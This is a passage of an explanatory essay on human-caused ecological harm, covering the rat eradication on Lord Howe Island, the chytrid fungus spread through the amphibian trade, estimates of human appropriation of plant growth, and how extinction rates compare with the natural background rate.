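In Singapore the harm depended on demand. Planters would have cleared less forest if English tanners had bought half as much gambier, and much of the clearing would have stopped if the tanners had stopped buying it. The rats on Lord Howe Island bred, so their numbers soon depended very little on how many had landed. Suppose 20 rats got ashore and became 100,000 in two years, which takes about 12 doublings, or one every two months. If 200 had landed instead, they would have reached 100,000 only six or seven months sooner. The outcome for the birds would have been the same if the owner had never sent another ship to the island.

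Roy and colleagues make this point more generally. Even if people introduced no more species, the ones already established would keep spreading, and some begin to spread only long after they arrive. Preventing introductions is therefore much cheaper than controlling species afterwards, and the volume of current trade is a poor guide to how much harm past trade is still doing.

### Clearing the island a century later

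Islanders fought the rats from the start with guns, dogs, poison and a bounty on tails, mostly to protect their homes, gardens and the kentia palm, whose seed they exported. By the early 2000s they were putting out more than 4.5 tonnes of bait a year on about a tenth of the island, while the rats in the rest of the forest went on eating snails and seeds.

Eradicating rats from whole islands like Lord Howe became realistic only late in the twentieth century, once New Zealand conservationists had stronger poisons and could drop bait from GPS-guided helicopters. A 2001 study found eradication feasible on Lord Howe. Economists calculated benefits of 17 times the cost, and expected higher palm seed yields alone to cover the cost within five years. The eradication still didn't begin until 18 years after the study, mainly because residents disagreed bitterly about spreading poison where they lived.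 When the island's governing board asked them in 2015, 108 favoured eradication and 93 preferred to keep controlling the rats.

The baiting took place in June and July 2019. Two helicopters spread 47 tonnes of bait over 85 percent of the island, according to the Lord Howe Island Board's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (2025). Workers set out more than 19,000 bait stations around the houses and another 4,300 inside buildings. They had first caught all of the roughly 230 woodhens, and over a third of the island's currawongs, to keep them away from the poison.

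The New Daily (2021) put the cost at 15 million Australian dollars, or about 34,000 for each resident. After that estimate, a resident saw two live rodents in April 2021, and the hunt that followed caught dozens of rats. A 2023 survey found that the island almost certainly had no rodents left. The total cost is higher than the estimate because of the hunt and because inspectors and detection dogs will have to check arriving boats and planes indefinitely to keep the rats out.

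This is still a small sum for a government, and the method usually works. Roy and colleagues report that 88 percent of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded. The Tasmanian Government (2024) reports that it cost 24 million dollars to clear rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island, which is much larger than Lord Howe but has no permanent residents.

The recovery on Lord Howe was quick. Lord Howe Island Signal's *Back from the Brink* (2025) reported that the latest woodhen survey found at least 1,638 birds. A wood-feeding cockroach that biologists had presumed extinct on the main island turned up again, and palm seedlings now cover the floor of the mountain forests. Weeds are spreading too, now that rats no longer eat their seeds.

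The stick insect also survived, but barely. It was once so common that people found 68 in a single tree hollow, but it was last seen on Lord Howe in the 1920s. In 1964 a climber found a dead one on Balls Pyramid. In 2001 two searchers climbed the rock at night and found three alive on one shrub, and a search the next year found 24. Biologists took two pairs into captivity in 2003. One female nearly died before laying 248 eggs, and by the end of 2018 every captive member of the species descended from her and her mate. Zoos have since hatched nearly 19,000 and aim to return the species to Lord Howe.

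No one has found a surviving population of the thrush, the gerygone or the white-eye. Eradicating the rats in 1919 might have saved all three.

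## The chytrid fungus and the amphibian trade

Frogs began vanishing from mountain streams in Australia and the Americas in the 1970s. Lord Howe's islanders could see the rats, but for about twenty years nobody knew what was killing the frogs. The main cause was a fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd), which people had carried between continents, at least partly by trading live amphibians for meat, medicine and pets. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) describes the greatest recorded loss of biodiversity from a disease and attributes almost all of it to Bd.

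### How a skin infection stops the heart

The chytrid fungus Bd grows in the outer skin of amphibians and thickens it. Fungal skin infections rarely kill other vertebrates, but amphibians breathe partly through their skin and use it to control the water and salts in their bodies (*The Deadly Chytrid Fungus*).

*Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis, a Cause of Catastrophic Amphibian Declines* (Voyles, Young and colleagues, 2009) explains how the infection kills green tree frogs. The skin of sick frogs transported salts at less than half the normal rate. Sodium in their blood fell by about 20 percent and potassium by about 50 percent. Heart muscle needs both to keep beating, and the frogs died when their hearts stopped. The team gave some of the sick frogs an electrolyte supplement to test whether the missing salts were responsible. These frogs lived 20 hours longer than the untreated ones, according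 to Mongabay's *Scientists uncover mystery of how frog plague kills its victims* (2009). This supports the explanation, though the supplement did not cure the frogs.

It is harder to see how a disease like this could kill every last member of a species. An infection that kills its hosts usually dies out first, because each sick animal meets fewer and fewer healthy ones. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of a population that escapes infection, $s$, satisfies

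$$s = e^{-R_0(1-s)}$$

where $R_0$ is the number of animals that one sick animal infects at the start of the outbreak. If $R_0 = 2$, then $s \approx 0.20$. So if 1,000 frogs live along a stream and every infected frog dies, about 200 survive and can breed again.

But Bd infects hundreds of species, and some carry it without dying. Suppose tolerant frogs on the same stream keep releasing spores, so that the fungus kills half of the remaining vulnerable frogs each year, and breeding then adds a fifth to the number left. The vulnerable population shrinks by 40 percent a year, and after ten years the 200 survivors are down to about one. The tolerant frogs keep the infection going however rare the vulnerable species becomes, much as seeds and fruit kept Lord Howe's rats numerous.

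### Twenty years without a cause

Few biologists monitored amphibians before 1980, and they blamed habitat loss for most of the declines they noticed. Then reports of declines began to come from forests that nobody had cleared. According to *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines*, herpetologists acknowledged a worldwide problem at their first world congress in 1989, but they still debated whether some of the declines were natural fluctuations.

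Biologists often arrived after the frogs had gone, which made the declines hard to investigate. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, Karen Lips describes returning in December 1996 to a protected site in Central America where the habitat was intact and the weather perfect for frogs. Many of the frogs her team caught died in their hands, and over the next few weeks they found dozens more dead or dying, which gave them bodies to examine. In 1998 researchers reported the same fungus in dying frogs from Central America and Australia, and a year later Joyce Longcore and colleagues formally described it from animals that had died at the National Zoo in Washington.

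In many places, the worst amphibian declines were over by the time scientists discovered the disease. Scheele and colleagues found that declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades earlier.

Researchers can now use museum collections to test some older cases. Frogs died off at the Boracéia research station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest between 1979 and 1982, and some scientists blamed the climate or extreme weather. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) reports that a team tested more than 370 preserved frogs of 17 species from the station. None of those collected before 1979 carried Bd, but more than half of those from the 1980s did.

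The infected frogs belonged to species that had never declined, and the team found no infection in the species that had declined most. The researchers suggest that the vulnerable frogs died before anyone could collect them, while tolerant ones lived on with the fungus. The museum frogs don't rule out another cause for the vulnerable species' deaths, but the timing makes Bd by far the most likely one. The reservoir explanation also predicts a stream full of infected but healthy frogs.

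### Where the fungus came from

Researchers had proposed Africa, the Americas and Asia as the fungus's source. *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus* (Weldon, du Preez and colleagues, 2004) argued for southern Africa, based on infections in old specimens. *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues, 2018) compared the genomes of 234 samples from around the world. One lineage, sampled mostly from wild Korean frogs that weren't visibly ill, had about three times as many variable sites as any other. A population founded by a few migrants starts with only the variants they carried, so this high diversity suggests that the fungus has been in Korea for a long time.

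They also estimated the age of the global panzootic lineage, the strain they hold responsible for the worldwide die-offs. (A panzootic is a pandemic among animals.) Samples collected later had more mutations, and from this they calculated a rate of about $7.3 \times 10^{-7}$ mutations per site per year in the nuclear DNA. One stretch they used has 1.66 million sites, so it gains about 1.2 mutations a year. A sample that differs from the common ancestor at 120 of those sites is therefore about a century removed from it.

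This method dated the common ancestor to around 1898, with a plausible range of 1809 to 1941. A separate calculation from mitochondrial DNA gave 1962, with a range of 1859 to 1988. An earlier estimate, which placed the ancestor about 26,000 years ago, was based on an assumed mutation rate more than 300 times slower.

These dates fit the growth of the amphibian trade in the twentieth century, but the ranges are wide enough to fit many other explanations. The infected animals in the trade are better evidence. O'Hanlon's team found every major lineage of the fungus in traded amphibians, and in ten cases the animal carried a strain foreign to the place where it was found. Nobody knows which shipment first carried the panzootic strain out of Asia. It may not have been a shipment of frogs, since amphibians also travel by accident in other cargo, as Asian toads did when they recently reached Madagascar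 in mining equipment.

O'Hanlon's team had grouped a Brazilian strain with an Asian one and could not tell which way it had spread, but Ribeiro, Ernetti and colleagues (2025) have since traced it to Brazil in *Origin and global spread of an endemic chytrid fungus lineage*. FAPESP, the foundation that funded the work, reports in its release *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil* that the strain was there by 1916, about two decades before bullfrog farming began in the country. The researchers combined genetic tests of farmed and exported bullfrogs with records of 3,617 trade routes, and concluded that exporters of frog meat had spread the strain to the United States and from there to South Korea.

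Bruce Waldman, a co-author of the 2018 paper, told The Wildlife Society in *Lethal frog fungus has origins in Brazil* that the evidence for a Brazilian origin was strong. But the Brazilian strain is less deadly than the panzootic one, which still probably came from Asia. The revision strengthens the case against the trade.

Old infections are another complication. *Early 1900s Detection of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Korean Amphibians* (Fong, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) reports Bd in three frogs collected in 1911, and Ribeiro's team found it in French toads from 1915. The Korean infections fit an Asian origin for Bd well. The French ones show that some form of Bd was in Europe long before the known die-offs there, although museum specimens often don't preserve enough DNA to identify the strain.

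### The dispute over 501 species

Scheele's team counted 501 species that had declined at least partly because of the disease, or 6.5 percent of all described amphibians. Ninety of these species were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. All but one of the declines involved Bd.

To reach these figures, the researchers searched the international Red List of threatened species and the scientific literature, and consulted amphibian experts around the world. They attributed a decline to the disease if someone had diagnosed fatal infections in wild animals. If nobody had, which was common for species that vanished before 1998, they accepted declines that were consistent with the fungus, for instance because other species in the same place crashed at the same time. They graded the evidence as expert opinion alone for 58 species,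 one or more kinds of circumstantial evidence for 420, and good sampling from before and after the decline for only 23.

Lambert and colleagues (2020), in a comment in *Science*, tried to reproduce the grades from the published data table and couldn't. About 22 percent of the relevant cells were blank or lacked a clear answer. More than half the species ended up with a different grade, and many fell from the second-highest grade to the one for expert opinion alone. For over three quarters of the 23 best-documented species, the cited references did not clearly support the top grade. Lambert and colleagues accepted that the fungus had harmed amphibians, but doubted that anyone could tell from this work which species it had harmed, or how many.

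Scheele and colleagues (2020) replied in their *Response to Comment* that the table had never contained all the evidence. They had drawn on 454 references and on people who knew the species. They added that Lambert's stricter method cast doubt on some of the best-established cases, including the collapse of salamanders in northern Europe. They also argued that old papers can still be useful even if they attribute a decline to something else. For example, a 1989 study recorded a decline in Australia's corroboree frogs during a drought, and later work showed that the fungus was involved.

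Lambert's team seems right about the table. Other researchers can't check grades that depend on unrecorded judgements, and the reply more or less concedes that some did. But a grade that nobody can reproduce isn't evidence that the fungus was harmless. The Boracéia result also supports blaming Bd for declines before its discovery, at least at one site. In October 2026, Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project's *Prior exposure to chytrid fungus does not protect harlequin toads* (2026) still put the number of species that had declined or disappeared at roughly 200. It is safest to treat 501 as an informed guess and conclude that the fungus helped wipe out dozens of species. The count could also be too low in places, since some frogs died out before anyone described them.

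### Unknown harm and disregarded harm

Someone who exported live bullfrogs in 1975 needed the bullfrogs, so any harm to them was harm as a means. The exporter had no use for the wild frogs in a Panamanian stream and would have earned just as much if that stream had never held any, so under the sorting test the harm to the wild frogs was indifferent.

This exporter counts as indifferent, as does the developer who floods a valley without ordering a survey, because the test ignores what the agent knew. The word sounds wrong for someone who had never heard of Bd and may have been fond of wild frogs. The test also leaves out whether the agent would have acted differently after learning of the harm, which matters for prevention. If the agent would have, the harm comes from ignorance and a warning could stop it. Otherwise the agent is disregarding the harm, and stopping it takes a law, a financial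 cost or a change in what the agent wants.

Unlike Singapore's planters, who could have heard warnings like Wallace's, frog traders before 1998 had no warning about Bd, and nobody could test a shipment for a fungus that no one had described. They did know that animals carry diseases, so we might call them careless for not using quarantine. But most of the harm seems to have come from ignorance, since the declines peaked in the 1980s. Traders who cared deeply about wild frogs would have done about as much damage in those years as traders who didn't care.

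Ignorance became a weaker excuse for spreading the chytrid fungus Bd after its discovery in 1998, yet Brazil was still exporting frogs to the United States in 2009. The World Organisation for Animal Health added Bd to its list of diseases in 2008, and O'Hanlon's team considered the continued trade in infected animals a biosecurity failure despite that listing. Matthew Fisher, a member of the team, told Mongabay (2018) that this trade was putting the world's amphibians "recklessly at risk".

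Many people who bought a pet frog in 2010 had probably never heard of the fungus, and an exporter who stopped selling might have lost the business to a competitor. The trade as a whole can keep causing harm even though many of the people in it don't know about the harm or can do little about it alone.

### After the discovery

Governments acted faster on a related fungus that attacks mainly salamanders. Researchers discovered *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* in European fire salamanders in 2013, and the pet trade had probably brought it from Asia. The United States banned imports of 201 salamander species in 2016, and Canada restricted imports of all salamanders the next year. In October 2026, Penn State still described the fungus as a possible future threat to North America. The bans may have helped, but the fungus might not have arrived in those years even without them. *Electrolyte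 imbalances and dehydration play a key role in Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans chytridiomycosis* reports that there are still few trade rules to stop it spreading further.

In The Scientist's *Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found*, Lips argued that controls on Bd itself are still worthwhile, even though it is now on every continent with amphibians: "maybe one horse got out, but there are other horses in the barn". Strains differ in how deadly they are, and O'Hanlon's team found three hybrids, which shows that a new arrival can exchange genes with the strain already present. By contrast, a second shipload of rats would have changed little on Lord Howe Island.

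Zoos and conservation projects breed frogs in captivity when a species can't survive in the wild, but releasing them is difficult where the fungus persists. The Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project reported in October 2026 that earlier exposure to the fungus does not protect harlequin toads, the group it considers worst affected. Heat treatment is a common way to clear infections, but it lowers sperm levels (Runwal, *Heat therapy for sick frogs lowers sperm levels*, 2026), which is a serious drawback in a breeding programme. Choosing release sites carefully may be more promising. The Panama project's *Climate Refuges May Be Key To Restoring Imperiled Amphibians* (2026) describes research that identified places in Panama where frogs might persist despite the fungus.

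Some wild populations are recovering without treatment. SciTechDaily's *These Toads Are Surviving a Deadly Fungus* (2026) suggests that some toads survive because they develop a range of antimicrobial substances earlier in life. *Frogs wear bacterial suits of armor to fight off deadly fungus* (Baisas, 2026) reports that skin bacteria protect some tropical frogs. In Ecuador, the surviving species now coexist with the fungus, according to *Rapid emergence of an amphibian pathogen* (2026).

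By 2019, only 60 of the 292 surviving species whose trends Scheele's team knew showed early signs of recovery, mostly small increases in single populations. A species that had lost more than 90 percent of its numbers typically had less than a 1 in 10 chance of recovering.

Researchers who returned to the Boracéia station between 2022 and 2024 found 12 of the 17 species in the museum collection but could not find the other five. Most of the station's amphibians appear to have recovered since the early 1980s. The fungus still infects them, but species that once declined now seem to tolerate it.

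## How much of the world's plant growth people take

The rats and the fungus kept spreading after people had moved them, whereas farming takes land, water and sunlight every year, and wild animals have to live on what remains. An economy's throughput is the rate at which it takes in land, energy and materials. If indifferent harm rises with throughput, a bigger economy endangers more of whatever people's plans leave out. Ecologists can partly test this by measuring farming, forestry and building in a single unit, the amount of plant growth that people take.

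### Potential growth and what is left of it

Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into sugars. They burn some of the sugar to stay alive and put the rest into new leaves, wood, roots and seeds. This new growth is called net primary production, or NPP, and researchers usually measure it in tonnes of carbon a year. Nearly every land animal lives on it, directly or by eating other animals.

Human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP, is the part of potential plant growth that people harvest or prevent:

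$$\text{HANPP} = NPP_{pot} - NPP_{eco} = HANPP_{luc} + HANPP_{harv}$$

Here $NPP_{pot}$ is the plant growth that would occur in today's climate if nobody used the land, and $NPP_{eco}$ is the growth left in ecosystems after the harvest. $HANPP_{luc}$ is the growth that land use prevents. $HANPP_{harv}$ is the growth that people and their livestock remove, plus whatever dies in the process, such as the roots of a harvested crop. Researchers have to estimate potential growth with a computer model of vegetation because they cannot measure a forest that is no longer there.

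Suppose a hectare of forest produces new plant matter containing 6 tonnes of carbon a year, and a farmer turns it into a wheat field. The field usually grows less than the forest did, because wheat covers the ground for only part of the year and a single crop uses light and soil less fully than a mixture of wild plants. The table applies to this hectare the average shares for the world's cropland from *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013).

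| Tonnes of carbon per year | 1910 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential growth | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Growth prevented by land use | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Growth harvested | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Growth left in the field | 0.6 | 0.6 |

HANPP is 5.4 tonnes in both years, or 90 percent of potential growth. The farmer in 2005 harvests about two thirds more without leaving less for wild species, because the field is more productive.

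A farmer who replaces forest with wheat harms the deer that would have fed on the forest plants, but only through indifference. If a deer comes back and eats the wheat, it is in the way, and the farmer may shoot it.

### Why estimates run from 19 to 30 percent

Peter Vitousek and colleagues made the first well-known estimate in 1986, and their result depended heavily on what they counted as taken. People and livestock directly ate or used about 4 percent of plant growth on land. Including everything that grew on cropland, along with other growth that people diverted or destroyed, raised the share to 31 percent. Adding the growth that land use had prevented raised it to 39 percent.

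Later teams mostly used the formula above. *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production* (Haberl, Erb and colleagues) estimated HANPP for 2000, and Krausmann's team tracked it from 1910 to 2005. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) mapped it year by year in cells about a kilometre across. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) used HANPP to set one of the planetary boundaries, proposed limits on how far people can disturb the Earth without risking the fairly stable conditions of the past 10,000 years.

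| Estimate | Year | HANPP, billion tonnes of carbon | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberl and colleagues | 2000 | 15.6 | 23.8% | Potential growth that year |
| Krausmann and colleagues | 2005 | 14.8 | 25% | Potential growth that year |
| Richardson and colleagues | 2020 | 16.8 | 23.5% | Potential growth that year |
| Richardson and colleagues | 2020 | 16.8 | 30% | Average growth before industry |
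| Matej and colleagues | 2020 | 11.7 | 19% | Potential growth that year |

Richardson's team expresses the 16.8 billion tonnes of plant growth that people take as both 23.5 and 30 percent of potential growth, using two baselines. In the team's model, potential growth rose from about 55.9 billion tonnes before industry to 71.4 billion by 2020, because extra carbon dioxide in the air makes plants grow faster. The team prefers 30 percent, which uses the pre-industrial baseline, because the extra growth absorbs some of the carbon that people emit, so people should not treat it as more to harvest. This is a sensible way to set a target, but 23.5 percent better describes the share of today's potential growth that people take. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Biosphere integrity* omits the distinction when it reports that humans use 30 percent of "the available energy from nature".

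The studies also used different models of potential growth. Krausmann's team counted less carbon than Haberl's but got a higher share, because it estimated potential growth at about 59 billion tonnes and Haberl's team estimated about 66 billion. Matej's lower figure is not evidence that people took less in 2020 than in 2005, because her team changed the method. Among other changes, it calculated two estimates of how much cattle eat and used the lower one, whereas earlier studies had used the higher one.

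Richardson's team provisionally set the limit at 10 percent of pre-industrial growth, with high risk beginning at 20 percent. It estimates that people passed 10 percent in the late nineteenth century. The team reasons that the safe level must be well below the present one, because many indicators of the living world have declined badly at the present level. That supports a limit somewhere under 30 percent, but not 10 percent in particular. A limit of 10 percent would also be extremely hard to meet. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* converts it to 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and in Matej's data cropland alone accounts for 5.9 billion.

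The share also varies widely by region. In Matej's data, people take 36 percent of potential growth in Europe and 14 percent in Latin America. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) maps HANPP and a measure of ecological disruption for every year since 1600. It sets local thresholds by comparing both measures with independent indicators of ecosystem health. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state*, well over half of all land now exceeds such thresholds.

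### Seventeen times the output, twice the plant growth

Between 1910 and 2005, by Krausmann's figures, the human population grew almost fourfold and economic output grew about 17-fold. HANPP only doubled, from 13 to 25 percent of potential growth. If we write HANPP as proportional to $Y^a$, where $Y$ is economic output, these figures give

$$a = \frac{\ln(14.8/6.9)}{\ln(17.6)} \approx 0.27$$

so each doubling of output went with a rise of about 20 percent in HANPP. The exponent describes one century of history and could easily be different in the next.

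Higher yields are much of the reason HANPP grew more slowly than population. In the first half of the twentieth century, people appropriated about 2.1 tonnes of plant growth for every tonne they harvested. By 2005 they appropriated 1.6 tonnes. If HANPP per person had stayed at its 1910 level, the total in 2005 would have been about 25 billion tonnes, more than 40 percent of potential growth.

Fossil fuels explain much of the rest. Coal and oil replaced firewood, and tractors replaced horses and oxen, whose feed took up 15 to 20 percent of all farmland in Austria before 1950. Economic output outgrew HANPP by even more than population did, mainly because food and timber became a much smaller part of the economy.

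HANPP still follows farm production closely. When Soviet agriculture collapsed after 1990, HANPP fell from 22 to 16 percent of potential growth across the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe. So a growing economy, including one that AI systems expanded, may take much more plant growth or only slightly more, depending on its sources of energy and materials. Krausmann's team projected that HANPP would reach 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if past trends continued, and 44 percent if people also burned plants for fuel on the largest scale then under discussion, about six times the existing level.

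### Harm that HANPP does not count

Fossil fuel let people take less plant growth, but it also warmed the climate. HANPP leaves out that warming and most of the damage from producing higher yields. Krausmann's team noted that the world's irrigated area had doubled in 50 years, and that people had doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen in the environment, much of it from fertiliser.

This omission has become more serious as farming has intensified. In Matej's data, the world's cropland grew about 0.9 billion tonnes more carbon in 2020 than natural vegetation would have grown in its place. Asia's surplus was larger than the world total, because cropland in Africa still grows much less than the vegetation it replaced. When a field grows more than the forest it replaced, the "growth prevented" in the formula is negative, and HANPP goes down. A heavily fertilised field that pollutes a river can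 therefore have a lower HANPP than a low-yielding field that causes no pollution.

Both teams were similarly generous to forestry. They assumed that a managed forest grows as much as a wild one would, so a plantation of a single tree species adds to HANPP only what people harvest from it. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* raises the general problem that the composition of plant growth matters as well as the amount, and that fields and plantations are monocultures.

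In the figures from Richardson's team, subtracting 16.8 billion tonnes from a potential of 71.4 billion leaves 54.6 billion for ecosystems in 2020, almost as much as the world's land plants grew in a year before industry. If only the total amount of plant food mattered, the past three centuries would hardly have affected wild species. But faster growth in a distant forest doesn't help animals whose marsh is now a wheat field, and some of the extra growth goes into wood that few animals can eat.

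HANPP can still help predict where species disappear. Reiter, Plutzar and colleagues (2023), in *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change*, measured how the number of vertebrate species rises with plant growth in wilderness areas. They then used that relationship to predict how many species other landscapes should have lost, given the plant growth left in them. The predicted losses tended to be largest where other evidence also showed large losses, but they were too small on average. We would expect this if species are harmed both by people taking plant growth and by other causes. The rats on Lord Howe Island and the chytrid fungus, for example, would not have raised HANPP.

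### The weight of wild mammals

Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60 percent of the mass of all mammals, people 36 percent and wild mammals 4 percent.

Lior Greenspoon and colleagues made a more careful estimate in 2023. They collected population figures for several hundred species and used a model to estimate the others.

| Group | Total mass, million tonnes |
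|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| People | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

The mass of wild land mammals is plausibly between 13 and 38 million tonnes, and even the top of that range is only a tenth of the mass of people. Much of the total consists of large, common animals such as white-tailed deer and wild boar, so it is a poor guide to rare species, and a bat species could die out without changing any figure in the table.

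*Humans could become the greatest driver of biosphere net gain*, a 2026 preprint by Wong Hearing, Williams and colleagues, cites estimates of how the total mass of mammals has changed since 1850. The mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about 60 percent and that of marine mammals by about 70 percent, while that of livestock has risen by about 500 percent. All mammals together now weigh roughly three times as much as they did then.

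These losses are much larger than we would expect from the change in HANPP. People took less than 10 percent of pre-industrial plant growth in 1850 and take about 30 percent now, so the part they leave has shrunk by roughly a quarter, ignoring the extra growth from carbon dioxide. If wild land mammals had declined in proportion to their food supply, they would have lost about a quarter of their mass instead of 60 percent. Hunting probably explains much of the difference. Farmers also took much of the most productive land, and many large mammals cannot live in the fragments left between fields.

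The explanation is simpler for marine mammals, because whalers killed whales for oil and meat. The harm was a means of getting those products, and it had almost nothing to do with plant growth on land.

### What a 73 percent average decline means

The most widely quoted figure for the decline of wildlife comes from the Living Planet Index, which tracks thousands of populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Price (2026), in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, reported the latest result, an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. This is an average of the trends in those populations, so the share of animals lost could be much larger or smaller, although many readers take it to mean that 73 percent of the world's wild animals have gone.

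In simplified form, the index for $n$ populations is the geometric mean of their changes in size:

$$I = \left(\frac{N_1(2022)}{N_1(1970)} \times \dots \times \frac{N_n(2022)}{N_n(1970)}\right)^{1/n}$$

The real calculation first combines populations of the same species, and then gives more weight to groups and regions with more species.

Suppose a lake has 10,000 fish and 100 frogs. If the frogs fall to one and the fish hold steady, the index is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.01} = 0.1$, an average decline of 90 percent, although only 1 percent of the animals are gone. The index is also 0.1 if the fish fall to 100 and the frogs hold steady, but in that case 98 percent of the animals are gone.

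A few collapsing populations can therefore pull the index down. Brian Leung and colleagues showed in 2020 that the average decline then recorded, more than 50 percent, depended on fewer than 3 percent of the populations. When they left those out, the average trend became a slight increase. The collapses still matter, because conservationists want to find populations that have fallen by 99 percent, but the average is a poor guide to how a typical population is doing.

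Other critics object to the arithmetic. If one population rises from 100 to 150 and another falls from 100 to 50, the total is unchanged, but the index is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.87$, a decline of about 13 percent. Falko Buschke and colleagues found in 2021 that random fluctuations could lower the index in a similar way, even when populations had no overall trend. In 2024 Anna Toszogyova and colleagues identified more biases, including one in how the index handles counts of zero. They noted that other analyses of the same data had found roughly balanced increases and decreases, but they did not conclude that wildlife was doing well.

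The data also come from populations that people happen to monitor, not a random sample of the world's animals. The index is useful evidence that many monitored populations have crashed, but 73 percent is probably too high even as an average trend. The index also doesn't separate fish that people caught from birds that lost their marsh, so it can't show how much of the decline was a side effect.

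## Current extinction rates against the natural rate

Extinction is permanent, whereas a population that has fallen by 73 percent can still recover. Species also die out naturally, so to judge how many extinctions people have caused, we need to know how many would have happened anyway. The background extinction rate is the rate at which species disappear without human influence and outside mass extinctions.

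Biologists usually give extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), a unit that Stuart Pimm and colleagues introduced in 1995. At 1 E/MSY, a group of a million species loses one a year, and a group of 10,000 loses one a century.

### Lifespans and family trees

Fossils show roughly when a species appeared and when it vanished. Marshall (2023), in *Forty years later*, puts the median lifespan of a species at about two million years. If the chance of dying out stays constant, the background rate is then

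$$\mu = \frac{\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.35 \text{ E/MSY}$$

Fossils can make the natural extinction rate look too low or too high. Common, widespread species leave the most fossils and tend to last longest, which lowers the estimate. But a species' oldest and youngest known fossils rarely date from its first and last years, so its lifespan looks shorter than it was, which raises the estimate. A species that gradually changed into one with a new name also raises it, because the change looks like an extinction even though the lineage survived.

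In the other method, biologists compare the DNA of living species to build a family tree and estimate when the lineages split. The tree leaves out extinct species, but past extinctions still affect its shape. Suppose each lineage splits at a rate of 0.3 per million years and dies out at a rate of 0.1. For most of the group's history, the number of lineages with living descendants grows at about 0.2 per million years. Close to the present it grows at about 0.3, because the newest lineages have not had time to die out. The difference gives the extinction rate, here 0.1 E/MSY. A recent burst of new species would produce the same pattern, so the estimate depends on assuming that the rates stayed steady.

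Biologists would overestimate the natural extinction rate if their evolutionary trees omitted species that people wiped out. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* therefore includes such species in its tree as if they were still alive.

*The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) reports that most estimates of the background rate lie between 0.1 and 1 E/MSY. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues found a rate of about 1.8 for mammals in 2011. In 2015, Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues argued for a value near 0.1, while Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues used 2 to avoid exaggerating the human effect. The highest of these values is 20 times the lowest, so the same modern extinction rate could be 1,000 times the background rate or 50 times, depending on which value is used.

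### Nine expected extinctions

Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020), in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, applied the rate of 2 E/MSY to 29,400 species of land vertebrates from 1900 to 2050. The expected number of natural extinctions is

$$29{,}400 \times 150 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9$$

By their count, 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. They add another 515 species that have fewer than 1,000 animals left, assuming as a thought experiment that all of these die out by 2050. The total of 1,058 extinctions is about 117 times the number expected at the natural rate.

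Excluding species that are still alive, 543 were lost in 120 years against an expected seven, or about 77 times the background rate. Even 543 looks high for land vertebrates. Cowie and colleagues found only 314 mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians listed as extinct since 1500 in the 2020 Red List. The larger count presumably includes fish or unconfirmed extinctions.

Spread over 520 years, the 314 amount to a rate of about 21 E/MSY. Even with the smaller count and the highest background rate, land vertebrates are dying out about ten times faster than normal. The true multiple is probably larger, because nobody could record the loss of a species before naturalists had described it. Pimm and colleagues allowed for this in 2014 by counting each species only from the date of its description. For birds, amphibians and mammals described before 1900, they found rates of 49 to 72 E/MSY. For those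 described later, which tend to be rarer, the rates were 107 to 243 E/MSY.

### Dividing by all species or by the assessed ones

Kristen Saban and John Wiens counted 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years (Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Scientists have described about two million species, so this is a rate of about 0.9 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), which is within the background range. The true rate is probably higher, because biologists have assessed nearly all birds and mammals but very few insects or snails.

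But this division assumes that every described species survives unless someone has listed it as extinct, and the Red List covers only about 163,000 species. Dividing by that number instead gives 11 E/MSY.

The second figure is too high if assessors favour species that they already believe to be extinct. Cowie and colleagues give an extreme example. Of about 4,000 species of diving beetle, assessors had examined 24 and listed six as extinct, but it would be absurd to conclude that a quarter of all diving beetles have died out. (One of the six is in fact alive in New Caledonia.)

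A random sample avoids this bias. Cowie and colleagues used a random sample of 200 land snail species from around the world. Specialists judged the status of each, and the team estimated that 10 to 17 percent of all land snail species have died out. Snails suit this work because their shells remain after they die. For 19 species that lived only on Rurutu, an island in French Polynesia, searchers have found nothing but empty shells.

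Cowie's team then assumed that the same share of other land and freshwater species had gone extinct as of the snails, that land and freshwater species make up three quarters of all species, and that losses at sea were negligible. Three quarters of 10 to 17 percent is roughly 7.5 to 13 percent, or 150,000 to 260,000 of the two million described species.

| Extinctions since about 1500 | Number of species | E/MSY |
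|---|---|---|
| 912 recorded, all groups | 2 million described | 0.9 |
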